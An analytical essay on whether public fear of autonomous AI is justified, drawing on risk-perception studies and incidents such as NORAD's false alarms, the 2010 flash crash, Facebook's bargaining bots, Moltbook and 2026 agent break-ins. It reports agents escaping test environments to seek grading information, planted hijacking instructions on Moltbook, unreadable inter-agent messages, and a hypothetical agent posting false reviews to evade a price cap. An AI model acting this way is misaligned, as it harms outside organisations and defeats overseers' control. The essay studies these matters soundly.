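A motive for telling a story does not make the story false. Clark works for an AI company and Sacks is a venture capitalist, so each had an interest in the outcome, but one of them must be right about whether the danger is exaggerated. It makes sense to look for someone who doesn't share their motives. Wiener had no AI model to sell in 1960, when he made much the same argument about machines with badly chosen purposes.

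Most Americans have not shifted blame from the companies to the machines, as we would expect of people who hear the story if it worked as a shield. In Quinnipiac's poll, most distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and more worried about human misuse than about autonomous agents. The story might work better on a judge or a government buyer, who can decide who pays for a mistake. But Campolo and Crawford studied how people talk about AI, and showing that such talk helps anyone escape a penalty would require different evidence.

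Blaming the wrong people can also protect a company. Choi and Babcock, in *American Paranoia*, noticed that some news coverage traces the threat from AI to bad individuals and foreign states rather than AI companies. Their method was loose, since they gave ChatGPT a selection of articles from Fox News and The New York Times and asked it what the writers feared. Even so, the possibility makes Quinnipiac's comparison harder to interpret, because someone who worries about humans using AI to do harm may be thinking of a terrorist and may never have considered the company that sold him the software.

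## Whether incomprehension causes the fear, and what knowledge and fiction do to it

The three views lead to different predictions about what would happen if more people understood AI. If the fear rests on a misunderstanding, people who learn how the systems work should become less afraid. If the danger is real, they might stay just as afraid or become more so. If talk of autonomous machines shields the people in charge, learning more should mainly change whom people blame. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested parts of this, but most measured something other than fear of a machine with its own aims.

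Jones (2026), in *The psychology behind our anxiety toward black box algorithms*, attributes distrust of AI to incomprehension, writing, "We don't understand it, so we don't trust it." He contrasts AI with a car that starts when the driver turns a key and a lift that arrives when someone presses a button. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, people are likely to fear any hazard more when it is harder to understand, as with nuclear power or industrial chemicals.

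But most people who take lifts don't know how the controller decides which floor to visit next, and they trust the lift because it comes. Jones's examples suggest that people want machines to be predictable, which is different from understanding them. Anyone can understand how a roulette wheel works without being able to predict where the ball will land, and for decades people knew what aspirin would do without knowing how it worked.

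Jones also cites research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", a preference for flawed human judgement over an algorithm's. This preference is strongest after people see the algorithm make a mistake. Those people had just learned something about the algorithm, so their reaction is poor evidence that ignorance causes distrust.

Incomprehension leads to fear of a self-directed machine only if several things happen. Someone who can't see why a system acts as it does must be surprised by its behaviour and explain the surprise by supposing that the system has a mind. They must then believe that this mind has its own aims, and expect those aims to be hostile or at least beyond anyone's control. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold, so the evidence for each needs checking separately.

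### Dread matters more than unfamiliarity

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on why people fear some hazards more than others. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether the risk was new, whether people could control it and whether it could kill many people at once. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so two dimensions captured most of the differences between hazards. Dread risk is how catastrophic and uncontrollable a hazard feels, and unknown risk is how new and unobservable it seems.

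A hazard can be high on one dimension and low on the other. People rated microwave ovens as poorly known but did not dread them, and they dreaded handguns but considered them familiar. Nuclear power was high on both. Dread predicted which hazards people considered riskiest much better than the unknown dimension did, which suggests that incomprehension is not the main cause of fear. Dread also predicted which hazards people wanted the government to regulate strictly.

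Slovic's comparison of experts with everyone else does not show that knowledge generally makes people calmer about risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. But the experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the League's members ranked them 22nd. The experts mostly judged a hazard by how many people it killed in a year, whereas the others also cared about what might happen on the worst day.

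Unfamiliarity mattered more after an accident. Slovic observed that a train crash can kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because trains are familiar. An accident in a system that people consider poorly understood can cause great alarm even if it kills nobody, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. His example was Three Mile Island. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. People who can't tell why an agent misbehaved can't tell whether the next one will do something worse, so it isn't irrational for them to take such an accident as a warning.

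Slovic's results compare hazards, not people with different levels of knowledge, so they do not show whether someone who studied reactors for a year would fear them less. The results do suggest that a puzzling system will not frighten many people unless it also seems uncontrollable and able to do great harm.

### Why an unpredictable gadget seems to have a mind

The best experimental evidence concerns how surprise leads people to attribute a mind to something. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) ran six studies of why people treat objects as though they had thoughts and feelings. They suspected that people do this partly to make sense of things they can't predict or control. People know a great deal about how other people behave, and can use that knowledge to explain a machine.

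The research began with surveys of students. The more often a student's computer broke down, the more the student thought it appeared to have a mind of its own. The correlation was strong, at 0.52 in a group of 49, but people who are bad with computers might both break them more often and talk about them differently.

The next study was an experiment in which 32 people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets and rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. Each person saw half the gadgets described as predictable and half as unpredictable. For example, some people read that they could program Clocky, a furry alarm clock, to run away when they pressed snooze or to jump on top of them, while others read only that it would do one or the other. The unpredictable gadgets scored 2.02 on average and the predictable ones 1.69.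 The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so people mostly thought that none of the gadgets had a mind and were slightly less sure about the unpredictable ones.

Waytz and his colleagues then let 55 visitors to a Chicago museum use a computer to ask a robot called Asimo yes-or-no questions. Asimo's answers were unrelated to the questions. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes in random order, and others got eight of one answer and two of the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated Asimo's mind at 1.87 when the answers were evenly mixed, 1.57 when they were mostly yes and 1.26 when they were mostly no. When the researchers compared the groups in pairs, only the difference between the evenly mixed and mostly-no groups was clear.

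People may also see more of a mind in a machine simply because they are trying to work it out. In another study, 63 people watched videos of a robot doing jobs such as putting away dishes. The researchers asked about half of them to predict what it would do next, and paid them a dollar for each correct answer. These participants rated how much of a mind the robot had at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for the others, although the robot had done the same things.

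The participants may have been speaking figuratively, as people do when they say that a printer hates them. To check, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 volunteers as they rated the gadgets. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region that is active when people think about each other's minds. This counts against the figurative explanation, but the region is also active in other tasks, such as processing rewards, so the scans are inconclusive.

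These studies support one step of the explanation, but not the steps before and after it. The researchers varied how predictable the machines were, not how well people understood them. Someone who reads that Clocky will either run or jump knows its rule as well as someone who can program it. In the museum, visitors who got the even mixture of answers did not say they understood Asimo's thinking any less than other visitors did. A large network could be opaque and still behave very regularly, and nothing in these studies suggests that people would then see a mind in it.

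These studies do not show that unpredictability leads to fear. The museum visitors liked Asimo equally well however it answered. People found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient than the predictable ones, but the researchers did not ask whether anyone found them frightening. The last of the six studies gives a reason to expect less fear, because people who thought of a thing as having a mind found it more predictable and easier to understand. For example, a driver who decides that her car dislikes the cold has an explanation of sorts, and may worry less about it on a winter morning.

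### How the same puzzlement leads to dread or awe

People fear a mind when it might refuse to cooperate, not merely because it is a mind. Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck tested something close to this in *Can We Control It?* (2017). They showed people a video of robots and described the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as under human control. People who thought the robots were autonomous saw them as a greater threat to jobs, safety and what makes humans special, and were more opposed to robotics research.

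This is good evidence about what people fear, because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions. It provides little evidence about opacity, because a robot that explained why it was ignoring an order would be easy to understand but still disobedient. The description also went well beyond task autonomy, since a robot vacuum cleaner works on its own but doesn't choose whether to obey. People may have been reacting sensibly to being told that the robots might disobey.

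Unpredictability can also attract people. Waytz and Norton (2014), in a newspaper article about how to make robots less scary, describe a robot whose interactions with people got worse when it behaved predictably. They compare an unpredictable robot to a person who is nice on some days and mean on others, so everyone tries to figure them out. They recommend predictable robots for routine work but a little unpredictability for more emotional jobs. Waytz also led the study in which people found unpredictable gadgets less attractive, so the effect must depend on the machine, and people may enjoy surprises from a companion that they wouldn't want from an alarm clock.

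Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found stronger evidence of fascination in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). Across several studies, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Students who understood AI less well, for example, were more likely to use it for their assignments. The researchers traced this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program writes a poem feel awe because writing one seems to require human qualities. People who know about training and prediction are less impressed. But for tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities, such as analysing test results, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

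Tully and her colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, even though they also tended to think it was less capable, less ethical and somewhat more frightening. Ignorance may therefore cause both fear and fascination, and the fascination can be strong enough that people use AI anyway. These results refute the claim that people avoid what they don't understand, but they don't rule out that people fear it.

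The most plausible account is that incomprehension makes an AI system's abilities seem more remarkable and its limits harder to guess, and that people then feel awe or dread depending on how much is at stake and whether they think anyone can stop it. Similarly, a theatre audience that doesn't know how a conjuror makes a watch disappear enjoys the trick, partly because the owner will get the watch back. The same ignorance would be alarming if a stranger did this in the street. This account fits Slovic's finding about control and Złotowski's about disobedient robots, but it is pieced together from separate studies, none of which followed the same people through all the steps.

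It would also explain why so many people feel both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment on trust that used a survey of nine countries. In that survey, 73% agreed that AI has many beneficial applications, 62% found it exciting, 43% thought it dangerous and 36% found it "sinister". At least 16% must therefore have considered it both beneficial and dangerous.

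### What people who know more about AI do differently

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment to test how knowledge affects trust. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or completely obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

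The study also measured each person's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. It estimated how often people changed their answers when the suggestion came from AI, adjusting for differences such as age and education.

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
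| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with the least background are somewhat averse to AI, that people with a little rely on it too much, and that the best informed are more balanced. This rise and fall in reliance fits the familiar idea that beginners are overconfident. But the best informed changed their answers least often, so if rarely changing an answer indicates aversion, they were the most averse. A better reason to call them balanced is that they were better at choosing when to change. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased.

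Distrust may also make people ignore favourable evidence about a particular system. In the experiment, people with little general trust in AI paid less attention to whether the algorithm had finished its testing, while those with more trust were much more likely to follow a well-tested one. But the favourable evidence was a single phrase about "extensive testing and training", and a sceptic might reasonably want more.

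The study measured people's knowledge of AI but did not assign it, so another trait of well-informed people, such as a habit of checking things, could explain their choices. Very few participants were experts, as only 25 of roughly 9,000 got both quiz questions completely right. Someone can also reject an algorithm's advice about an aeroplane without being afraid of the algorithm.

Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, measured the fear more directly. They surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 and measured fear of a machine revolt separately from other worries, with statements such as "AI may one day act against human control." The average was 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly in the middle, and answers varied more than on any of the other eight scales. General anxiety about AI was higher, at 3.70. People who feared a revolt also tended to fear losing their jobs,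 but the correlation was moderate, at 0.42.

People who used AI were more anxious about it in general than people who did not (3.82 versus 3.60), but Chapman University and Anthropic found that heavier users in the United States worried less. On fear of a revolt, Uğur and Dursun found no clear difference between users and non-users. People who had used AI for six years or more scored about 0.6 points higher than those who had used it for a year or less, but the longer-use group had only 55 people, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

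The researchers recruited survey participants through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so the sample may not represent any country. The statement about human control measures a belief, and a person can agree with it without feeling afraid. Anxiety about AI rose strongly with willingness to learn about it, with a correlation of 0.61, but willing learners appeared less anxious when the researchers accounted for other attitudes. The simple correlation would fit a mixture of fear and fascination, but this reversal makes it hard to interpret and unwise to rely on.

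The strongest predictors of general anxiety were a suspicion that others use AI for surveillance or control, and a feeling that people overlook its consequences for society. Uğur and Dursun call this feeling "sociotechnical blindness", but Johnson and Verdicchio meant nearly the opposite by the term. They accused the public of missing exactly the things that made these respondents anxious.

Self-assessed knowledge seems to make no difference. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey of 403 American adults about 16 possible harms from AI. How much people said they knew about AI did not predict how concerned they were, in either a linear or a curved model. About three-quarters claimed at least moderate knowledge, and only one person said they knew nothing. People probably overestimated their knowledge, given how few passed Horowitz and Kahn's quiz.

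In a small experiment within the same survey, about half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each harm, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer text on superintelligence explained that a machine told to make money would try to stop anyone from switching it off. Across all 16 harms, the extra detail raised concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had settled views. By contrast, *Public Anxieties About AI* (2024) reports that most people in British focus groups denied any serious concern until the moderators gave examples, after which 88% admitted some. However, the focus groups had no comparison group, and people in a room together influence each other.

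These results count against the simplest prediction of the misunderstanding view, because better-informed people are not reliably less afraid. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly reply that nobody in these studies taught participants the difference between task autonomy and self-direction. Knowing which apps use AI, or having read about it in the news, is not the kind of knowledge they had in mind. The results also don't show that the danger is real, because a fear that knowledge doesn't change could be well founded or merely persistent.

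### What stories do to the fear

Fiction could give people a reason to think that the mind in a machine is hostile, which incomprehension alone does not. In *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Lee looked for a connection between fiction and fear in a national survey of 1,541 Americans. They found that about 26% had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. This fear was related to how much science fiction people watched or read, and to other fears, including those of loneliness, unemployment and drones.

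People who are afraid of many things may also be afraid of robots, whatever they watch. Someone who already worries about robots might also choose films about them. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations from an effect of the films.

Later surveys make a simple effect of science fiction on fear less likely. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter linked watching science fiction to reservations about robotics, but in 2022 Paul Brewer and colleagues found that people who watched more of it were more supportive of AI. Enthusiasm for technology might lead people both to watch science fiction and to support AI. Films may also promote the technology they warn against. David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, argues that films show audiences working versions of machines that don't exist yet, and that even frightening versions can create excitement. Sergey Brin's affection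 for *WarGames* is an example.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

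Frightening accounts of AI can therefore increase fear, at least for a short time. The result also weakens the claim that such fear distracts people from other dangers. A person can worry about an uprising without worrying less about a biased hiring program. But Hoes and Gilardi did not study parliaments or newspapers, which have to choose which dangers to focus on. Their headlines were also about real warnings, and a film that someone loved as a child may affect them differently.

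### An experiment that could settle the question

None of the studies described so far varied opacity itself and then measured fear. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied opacity in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). They asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a statistical model, and showed its workings to only some of them. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. They were no better at following it when it was right, and they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the details distracted them. The study measured how people used the model, which they had little reason to fear.

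A better test would use a system that could plausibly do harm, such as one that dispatches ambulances in a simulated city. All participants would watch it make the same decisions with the same results. Half would learn the true reason for each decision. The other half would read an equally long description of the system without the reasons, so that any difference between the groups came from understanding and not from the amount of text. The researchers would then ask both groups to explain a new decision, to check whether the explanations had worked.

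Control should vary as well, with half the people in each group given a button that stops the system. A further version could vary predictability by having the system sometimes choose at random between two equally good ambulances. This would separate understanding, control and predictability, which existing studies mix together. A person might, for example, understand a system that she can't predict, or be able to stop one that she doesn't understand.

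The questions afterwards should distinguish fear that the system would make a mistake from fear that it would pursue its own aims. They should also cover awe, how much of a mind the system seems to have, and whom people would blame if a patient died. The researchers could test whether fear distorts judgement by paying participants for accurate estimates of how often the system would fail in the next thousand calls. They could then show participants a record of its performance and see who changed their estimates.

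Such a study would need many more people than the 32 who rated Clocky. Suppose explanations reduce fear by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 390 people with explanations and 390 without. They would need about 3,100 people in total to have the same chance of detecting that a stop button changes the effect of explanations by that amount.

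The three views predict different results. If explanations reduced the fear that the system had its own aims, even without a stop button, that would support the view that the fear rests on a misunderstanding. If the button reduced fear and explanations had little effect, people would be responding to loss of control, as Wiener thought they should. If explanations mainly led people to blame the managers who chose the system's goal, that would be the best evidence so far for the critics of the shield.

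To test the effect of stories, the researchers would need a separate random assignment. Before using the system, participants could watch part of *The Terminator*, part of *WarGames*, or a documentary about ambulances. If people get the idea that the system has hostile motives from fiction, *The Terminator* should increase fear most among those who get no explanations. The researchers should measure fear again a month later, because an effect that lasts only a few days could hardly account for fears that last for decades.

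Testing the effect of lasting knowledge would take longer. A university could offer a free course on how machine learning works, assign places by lottery, and survey both the winners and the people who had to wait a year. The lottery would keep the comparison from being skewed by calm or curious people choosing to learn about AI. The ambulance experiment's limit is harder to remove, because giving people the true reasons for each decision would require a system simple enough for someone to explain, and nobody can yet explain the systems that people fear most.

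## Whether networked systems have acted on their own

Real events, as well as experiments, can help show whether networks have acted on their own. Since the 1970s, newspapers have reported several times that a network was out of control, and investigators have often worked out the cause afterwards. If the fear rests on a misunderstanding, they should have found human actions and ordinary faults. If the danger is real, they should sometimes have found systems that did harm before anyone could stop them. Critics who think the idea of autonomous networks shields people from blame would expect investigators to have found human decisions that nobody wanted to discuss.

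### What connection can do by itself

In Clarke's story, connecting the world's telephone exchanges is enough to make them conscious. Real connections simply turn one program's output into another's input, which can have dramatic results even if no program has an aim.

Suppose two online shops each own a copy of the same rare book, and each uses a program to set its price once a day. The first shop wants to be the cheapest, so its program sets a price 1% below the second shop's. The second shop has better reviews, so its program sets a price 25% above the first shop's. Each price rises by about 24% a day, because 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375. A book that costs $40 at the start of the month costs nearly $24,000 after 30 days.

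Neither owner wanted this, and neither program contains anything about $24,000. It is a runaway interaction, in which effects grow or spread because programs keep responding to one another. Either owner can easily stop the rise by setting a maximum price, and neither program will do anything to get around that limit.

Suppose the first owner replaces the program with an AI agent and tells it to sell the book for as much as possible. The agent's goal comes from this instruction and its training, and its tools and permissions let it pursue that goal. With a web browser and an e-mail account, it could write to collectors or post a false review of the other shop. If the owner caps the price on the shop's website, the agent might offer the book on a different one. The owner listed none of these steps and would forbid some of them, but they all serve the owner's goal, so the agent has task autonomy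 but not self-direction.

Connected agents can amplify one another's mistakes and also act on them. With more connections, an error can spread in more ways and its origin is harder to find. But nothing in the bookshop case suggests that a thousand bookshops would develop an aim that two lacked. A rough way to tell a runaway interaction from agency is to block the behaviour and see whether it stops or the system finds another way to the same result.

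### The missile alarms of 1979 and 1980

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military assistant called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He then called back to say that there were 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide how to respond. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account from Robert Gates, a later head of the CIA, who heard it from Brzezinski.

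The screens at NORAD had shown a simulated attack. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with the simulation, which "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

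A minor false alert followed on 28 May 1980, and a more serious one began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. NORAD's staff said they had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon screens at the Pentagon's command post showed an attack too. Three days later, NORAD set off another false alarm when it ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault.

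Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained the cause to their fellow senators. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the communications equipment randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

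Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were shown different attacks. The officers did not need to know what was wrong with the equipment, because they could check its output against other sources. They also had plenty of practice, since in 1979 staff held 78 conferences about signals that might have been threats to North America, as well as 1,544 routine conferences.

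Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them", and that it had not come close to nuclear war. But Scott Sagan of Stanford University argued, according to the National Security Archive, that officers might have been jumpier if the alarms had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

In the 1979 alarm, as in the film *WarGames* four years later, a simulation was mistaken for a real war. But NORAD's computers had no aim and no authority to launch anything. People had decided to test software on the live system and to check communication lines with messages in the same format as real warnings. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failures to procedural errors and too few checks on outgoing messages. NORAD later got a separate $16 million test facility and changed the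 message format.

Sagan also noticed that defence officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip, or whoever put in the wrong tape, rather than admit that their organisation had failed. Blaming a chip can protect a system's designers from criticism just as well as blaming an autonomous machine.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American stocks fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss before the market closed. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the sale behind the crash had relied on an algorithm "with no human participation".

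*SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (MarketWatch, 2010) presents edited findings from the two federal regulators, which describe a good deal of human participation. The market was already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It had once made a similar sale partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

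High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although there were few new buyers.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and traders resell each contract from the program ten times within a minute. The program sells 900 contracts in the first minute, which is 9% of 10,000. These sales and resales add 9,900 to the volume, so the program sells 1,791 in the next minute and 2,673 in the one after that, nearly triple its initial sales, although no new buyers have entered the market.

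The actual price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and no program tried to bypass it. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had paused automatically, as designed, to give people time to think. Some of those people feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Putting people back in charge had helped at NORAD, but here their caution made the crash worse for a while. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

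In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every trade in the index contract on that day and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. We would expect this from programs that follow their usual rules in unusual conditions, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machines had started to do something new. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they add that these firms did not build up large holdings compared with the size of the sale, so the firms could not cushion the fall for long.

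In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of one of the regulatory commissions, wrote that there was "no one culprit". This is fair, because the fund's sale might have done little harm on a calmer day. But human decisions still contributed to the crash. The fund chose a program that ignored price, trading firms chose when their programs would withdraw, and the exchanges had set their market-wide safeguards at levels that the crash never reached. Regulators could change some of these decisions, and within weeks they approved five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved by 10%.

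### Facebook's bots and their "secret language"

In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, lists the International Business Times headline "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" Readers of *Colossus* already knew a story that ends badly after two machines exchange messages no human can follow.

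*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes how researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. They rewarded the bots for getting good deals, but not for using good English. One bot produced lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", meaning it would take three items and leave the rest. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they adjusted the experiment and carried on rather than shutting it down out of fear.

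According to eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, the researchers found that the bots moved away from human language when both kept learning, so they kept one bot fixed. Each bot had been adapting to the other's messages, and nothing kept either using English. The odd language was therefore the result of a runaway interaction, though the bots also had a goal that the researchers had set.

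The newspapers were wrong about the shutdown and about any wish for secrecy, but right that the messages were hard for people to read. Kahn mentions that other researchers have often seen agents develop ways of signalling when they train together on a shared task, and he expects that future agents could do so in ways that people struggle to monitor. Messages between machines can therefore become unreadable to people without any intent to conceal, which makes it harder to supervise agents by reading their messages.

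### Moltbook, the forum for AI agents

Moltbook became famous in early 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post and people could only watch. Some posts called for encrypted channels that humans could not read. Kahn quotes a science website's headline that the network threatened "a 'total purge' of humanity". Kahn also quotes Elon Musk, who called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the moment when machines overtake people.

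Roytburg (2026) reported that Wiz, a security company, had found about 17,000 people behind the forum's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 per person. She concluded that most of the agents were not autonomous at all. The numbers don't establish this, since one person can start 88 agents and leave them running. But Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, found that he could pose as any agent on the site, and he said there was no way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post, according to Fortune (2026).

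MIT Technology Review reported that people posing as agents had written some of the most widely shared posts on Moltbook, according to *Moltbook's Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Kahn describes a check on the three most popular screenshots of agents discussing private channels. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

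Agents may well have written similar posts without any such help. Kahn explains that language models learn from human writing, including science fiction and internet forums, so a model posting on a forum for bots is likely to ask for privacy. Dhruv Batra, who worked on Facebook's 2017 experiment, pointed out that the models had probably also learned from news coverage of his bots. He called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Stories about plotting machines gave the models something to imitate, and some readers took the resulting posts as a sign that the stories were coming true.

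Kahn's explanation is less reassuring than it seems. The agents could use software tools on their owners' computers, and he admits that imitating a plot might then do as much damage as having one. One analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to take over any agent that read them. Wiz found an unsecured database with 1.5 million of the keys that give programs access to online services. The owners who gave their agents access to their computers and the people who ran the site without securing it made the important decisions. People who avoided Moltbook for fear of a robot uprising were right to stay away, but that fear might not have kept them off a forum with politer bots and the same unsecured database.

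### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies disclosed the incidents.

The companies reported the break-ins themselves, even though the news reflected badly on them, and no one had to unmask a person posing as an agent. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents in the OpenAI case were looking for information about how they were being graded, which suggests that the goal came from the test. Nobody at either company chose the break-ins, although the companies did choose the tests, the tools and the safeguards.

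The European Commission asked both companies for more information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. It can fine an AI developer up to 3% of yearly sales. The law exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers these tests, but according to Stanciuc, the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks. That question concerns what the companies did, regardless of what happened inside the agents. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, was less careful to mention people's role. Asked in September about an earlier incident with OpenAI's agents, he said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost", according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

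### The outages of November 2026

By November, many people were ready to suspect AI when several large computer systems failed within a week. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, linked the failures to a wave of panic buying. Goldstein (2026) also raised the suspicion of AI in the headline *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, but the article's summary said the outages weren't attacks.

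Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the official explanations.

| Date | Organisation | Effect | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | E-mail and office software failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | No flights could take off for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
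| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were late | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music and the App Store failed | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | A classified network went offline | Scheduled maintenance |

The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that anyone had caused them deliberately, and the companies agreed. Microsoft added that AI agents had not caused its outage. Its denial isn't proof, and it did not explain what its network fix was for. But if an AI system had caused all five failures, it would have had to make most of them appear to have different, ordinary causes.

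AI played an indirect part in at least one outage, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI tools had helped find security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install corrections. Clayton said that some systems, including the one at the National Security Agency, failed to restart properly after people installed the fixes.

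Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that the outages had made people realise how much they had handed over to "systems that we still, at this point, don't fully understand". He was right that people depend on these systems, but the outages may have seemed to form a pattern partly because they were getting more attention. Once the airports had stopped, even trouble signing in to the hotel chain Marriott's website became national news.

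### Which view the cases favour

The market crash is the clearest example of runaway interaction without aims. Facebook's bots and the missile alarms are also examples, although the errors at NORAD spread through the network without growing. These cases support the view that the fear responds to a real danger, especially in Wiener's version, in which people understand a machine too late. The crash also had the hidden interactions and the speed that Perrow warned about. But none of these machines had a will of its own, and a five-second pause in trading was enough to interrupt the crash, the worst of them. The critics of the shield can also point out that people readily blamed a chip or an algorithm for what was partly bad management.

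In both the Moltbook case and the November outages, people mistook human activity for machine activity. Marketers posed as agents, owners prompted their bots, and engineers installed faulty updates. This supports the view that the fear rests on a misunderstanding, and it fits Waytz's finding that people attribute more of a mind to things that behave unpredictably. Moltbook is also some of the best evidence for critics who say that talk of autonomous AI shields its makers from responsibility. Its makers advertised a community of autonomous agents, and people arguing about what the agents were plotting had less reason to ask who had left the database open.

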